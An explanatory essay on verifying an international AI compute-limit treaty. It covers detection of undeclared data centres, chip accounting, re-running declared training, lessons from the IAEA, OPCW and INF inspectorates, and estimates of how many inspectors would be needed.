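Even if an annex defines chips, clusters and training runs, people still have to check that each country complies. For example, if an agreement banned training runs above a set number of operations, inspectors would have to establish that declared data centres stayed under the limit and that no undeclared data centre was big enough to exceed it.

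How hard a treaty is to verify depends largely on the computing limit it sets. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a US non-profit that thinks building very powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

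The table below shows what a cheat would need to reach each limit in 290 days, if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Limit (operations) | Chips needed | Power | Data centres above that power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Fewer than in the next row |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Between the rows above and below |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |

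The data centre counts are 2023 estimates, and the count for 10 MW is probably too low because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites. As algorithms improve, a treaty that started with a limit of 10^26 would have to lower it, and its inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Analysts who search satellite images for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

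In the open test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that one study can't establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could also disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could then rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

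Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate, day and night. But so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm. The records belong to power companies, so a rival government would have to hand them over.

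Chip accounting starts at the factory. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the production line to a declared data centre. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. A cluster of a million chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

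At a declared site, inspectors can compare the chips' serial numbers with the official list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking a random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. But inspectors have to choose the sample themselves and be able to recognise a fake. As a warning of how people can stage an inspection, the paper cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

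The best evidence about a container-sized site may come from someone who works there. Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal what satellites can't, though a small site has few employees who might talk. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that evidence from people is too unreliable to verify an agreement by itself, but is useful as a second check that governments could set up fairly quickly.

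### Checking what the declared chips did

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre can't tell from the count alone whether the chips were used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, because the same hardware can do both.

One way to verify an agreement is to record a cluster's network traffic. Engineers would attach devices called network taps to the cluster's cables, and the taps would turn the data into short cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but inspectors can use it later to confirm that the operator has shown them the data unaltered. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a schematic design for such a device, but does not address the problem of undeclared computers.

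The chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because firmware can access them. He cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, plus another 4 years before enough chips had it.

Inspectors can then test the records by re-running part of the work. It might go like this:

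1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training and commits to them with fingerprints.
2. The developer declares which code and data produced the change from each copy to the next.
3. Inspectors pick a few of these stretches at random.
4. They repeat the training for those stretches on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.

Re-running 1 percent of a 10^25 FLOP training run would take a thousand chips about three days. The results may not match the original exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. An engineer has to decide whether a small discrepancy comes from rounding or from a false declaration.

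| Method | What it can detect | Does it work today? | Skills it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Undeclared sites above about 10 MW | Yes, unless someone disguises the site well | Image analysis, knowledge of cooling systems |
| Power records | Large, steady users of electricity | Only as a rough guide | Grid engineering, statistics |
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from the official list | Partly; new chips are easier to track than old ones | Auditing, customs work, supply chains |
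| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | Yes | Data-centre maintenance, languages |
| Hardware and network records | What declared chips did | Existing features help; stronger versions are in development | Chip and network engineering, cryptography |
| Re-running declared work | False accounts of a training run | Engineers are building pilots | Machine learning, cryptography |
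| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Yes, but unreliably | Interviewing, languages, employment law |

### Why researchers disagree about readiness

MIRI is more optimistic about inspection than about most of the technical methods. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification says that international inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately, using current technology, to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but governments could after about five years of serious effort.

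Most of this disagreement comes from comparing two different tasks. MIRI's inspectors would establish where the chips are, while the Oxford report examines whether a state can prove what its chips computed without revealing secrets. The Oxford report also makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

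The experts differ more sharply over confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data secret while proving which program processed it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is good enough to start verifying commercial models, though not to protect state secrets. He cites a demonstration in which UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined all inspected the code, then ran it on data they kept private from each other. Ansari rates the technology as needing more research for this purpose, because the version on Nvidia's H100 doesn't work across several chips at once and a large training run uses thousands. Harack also considers the newer Blackwell chips, which may explain part of the disagreement.

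Switching off chips is a crude way for governments to avoid waiting for better verification tools. Under MIRI's draft treaty, if the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This takes guards and electricians rather than cryptographers. But the same chips may be serving hospitals and businesses, so a country that wants to keep more of its computing running needs better tools.

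### What the nuclear and chemical inspectorates do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It reports that it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. In 2023, when the numbers of checks and locations were similar, its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to NEI Magazine. That is about 11 days per location.

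Inspectors can manage with so few days because cameras and seals monitor the material between visits, and analysts compare what inspectors find with the country's declarations and with public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Each analyst covers a set of countries and has to confirm or discard the entries by hand. The safeguards department has had roughly 800 to 900 staff and contractors in recent years, and only about a third of them are inspectors.

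The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) planned 210 inspections of chemical plants for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to *Agenda Item 13* (Indian delegation to the OPCW, 2025). The 2027 figure was normal before the pandemic. New inspectors need training before they can work, and the OPCW (2025) reported that 11 had completed it.

Pay would be a problem for an AI equivalent of the OPCW. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advert from early 2026, offers a fixed-term post at roughly $105,000 a year. That is little more than half the top salary on the US government's general pay scale, and the US government already struggles to compete with AI companies on pay.

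The OPCW's recent work in Syria shows how much of an inspection consists of reading documents. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme. The OPCW (2026) had visited 20 of them since March 2025, interviewed experts from the programme, and collected 19 samples and about 6,000 documents. Then in January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. At 200 pages a day, one person would need more than 250 working days to read them. An AI inspectorate would receive computer logs, which software can search quickly, but it would still need staff who can recognise a suspicious log.

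### How the United States built an inspectorate in months

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency the following month. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, inspections began on 1 July, and American teams visited more than 100 Soviet sites over the next 60 days.

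The agency could move that fast because the government already employed the people it needed. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been a military attaché in Moscow and had led the American liaison mission to Soviet forces in East Germany. The armed forces could transfer Russian linguists, missile specialists and officers who had studied the Soviet military for years. Inspectors practised on American missile bases before visiting Soviet ones. They also knew what to look for because the two sides had exchanged the dimensions and locations of their missiles.

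An AI inspectorate would start with much less than the missile inspectorate did. Most of the people who build and run large training clusters work for private companies, so the military cannot order them to join. Few of them will speak Mandarin well enough to question a Chinese engineer. AI chips and training methods also keep changing, whereas the missiles' measurements stayed the same.

Governments have people who know how to run an inspection. The On-Site Inspection Agency became part of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1998, and staff there know how to plan a visit at short notice, escort foreign inspectors and write a report that both sides will sign. An AI inspectorate could borrow those skills and hire mainly engineers.

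### Whose inspectors would they be?

The United States and the Soviet Union each used their own inspectors under the INF Treaty, while the IAEA and OPCW send international ones. *Who Watches?*, a project for Uppsala University by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, compared 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015.

| Type of agreement | Mechanisms | Countries inspect each other | An institution inspects |
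|---|---|---|---|
| Between two parties | 61 | 95% | 5% |
| Between several parties | 38 | 53% | 47% |

Institutions handled only 21 percent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which typically happen when one country suspects another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credibility matters most when the parties are hostile.

The study came out of an online research sprint, and its numbers aren't fully independent because one agreement can supply many mechanisms. Thirteen challenges are also too few to support a firm conclusion. The study counts what negotiators wrote into agreements, which doesn't show whether the inspections caught anyone. Its recommendation that governments start by inspecting AI companies directly goes beyond the data, because the agreements were between states.

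Even so, the pattern suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would probably rely on national inspectors. Each country would then need its own team, and people to escort the other country's inspectors. An international body could pool staff, but it would have to persuade both governments to trust inspectors from other countries around their most valuable computers.

### How many inspectors?

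In an illustration with invented numbers, a treaty covers 50 data centres, and inspectors visit each one four times a year. Every visit takes ten inspectors ten days each, including travel and writing the report.

50 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 person-days

If an inspector can spend 200 days a year on this work, the treaty needs 100 inspectors. Doubling any of the first four numbers doubles the total, so the most important assumptions are those that could be wrong by the largest factor.

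| Change to the illustration | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Teams of five | 50 |
| Monthly visits | 300 |
| Two inspectors on duty at every site at all hours | 500 |
| 335 sites, the low estimate for data centres above 10 MW | 670 |
| 1,325 sites, the high estimate | 2,650 |
| 1,325 sites, at the IAEA's rate of about 11 days per location | 73 |

The number of sites could affect the staff needed more than any other factor. With a limit of 10^24 operations, inspectors might have to cover 10,000 sites, which would take 20,000 people at the original rate. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring countries to move their AI chips into a few large data centres, as MIRI's draft does. This requirement could reduce the staff needed by more than any improvement in hiring would.

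The last row of the table shows the staff savings that might come from cameras, seals and good accounting. The savings would probably be smaller for AI, because a sealed container of uranium only has to stay shut, whereas a data centre has to keep running while its owner regularly replaces parts.

Only some of the 100 inspectors would have to be AI specialists. A team of ten might include four technicians to count and open servers, two network engineers, a power engineer, a machine learning engineer, an interpreter and a leader with arms control experience. The whole inspectorate would then need only ten machine learning engineers. That is a manageable number, though each would have to accept a government salary and travel for much of the year.

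The sum leaves out staff who don't carry out inspections. Analysts have to read satellite images and logs, engineers have to build and repair the monitoring equipment, and lawyers have to decide whether a finding amounts to a breach. At the IAEA's ratio, 100 inspectors would need about 200 other staff. IFP's estimates for CAISSI imply a yearly cost of $454,000 per person. At that rate, 300 people would cost about $136 million a year, or almost 14 times what Congress gives the centre now.

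### Are tools or people the bottleneck?

Some researchers think better tools matter more than extra inspectors. The hardware engineering firm Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification technology would let the two countries pace AI development without naive trust. The company is building a pilot system for re-running AI work on a rack of Nvidia chips, so it would benefit from more spending on such tools. It adds that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes the failures too.

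Harack makes a stronger argument for tools. Inspectors remember what they see, and nobody can prove that they won't repeat it, but both sides can read verification code in full and confirm that it passes on only the agreed result. If governments refuse to let foreign engineers near their most sensitive computers, hiring more engineers won't help. Ansari adds that the work is urgent because the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature, and more countries may learn to make advanced chips before those mechanisms are ready.

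But some simple methods lack only an institution with the power to require them, and more research on chips would not create one. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. One equivalent was a list of the hardware in a data centre, which any operator could produce. She rated its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand it.

Which shortage matters more therefore depends on what a treaty requires inspectors to verify. Governments could start counting declared chips as soon as they agreed on inspectors and gave them access, but proving what the chips computed will probably have to wait for better tools. Neither would solve the problem of small hidden sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be the first cause of verification failure as the limit falls.

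Each side would also need specialists to inspect the other's verification tools. Chinese engineers would want to take an American network tap apart before allowing it into a Chinese data centre, and American engineers would do the same with a Chinese one. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. They tested the instruments, and both governments gained people who had used them alongside the other side's scientists.

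### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. The website lists 1,171 signatories, and later reports put the number above 1,200.

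The statement doesn't ask for a pause now, and its supporters disagree about what the tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

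OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had talked with the White House about building the tools. The companies' support is useful because they employ many of the people who could build the tools. But the limits would apply to these same companies, so governments would still need to check the tools independently.

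The statement doesn't specify a budget, agency or number of staff. Two authors at IFP responded with a longer list of proposals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues treat verification technology and the government's ability to understand AI as separate needs. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, so they looked for preparations worth making anyway.

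A first team of ten inspectors, trained early, would cost about $4.5 million a year at IFP's rates. The team could practise at American and British data centres with the owners' permission, as Lajoie's inspectors did at American missile bases, and learn how long a visit takes before negotiators have to set the length of visits in a treaty.
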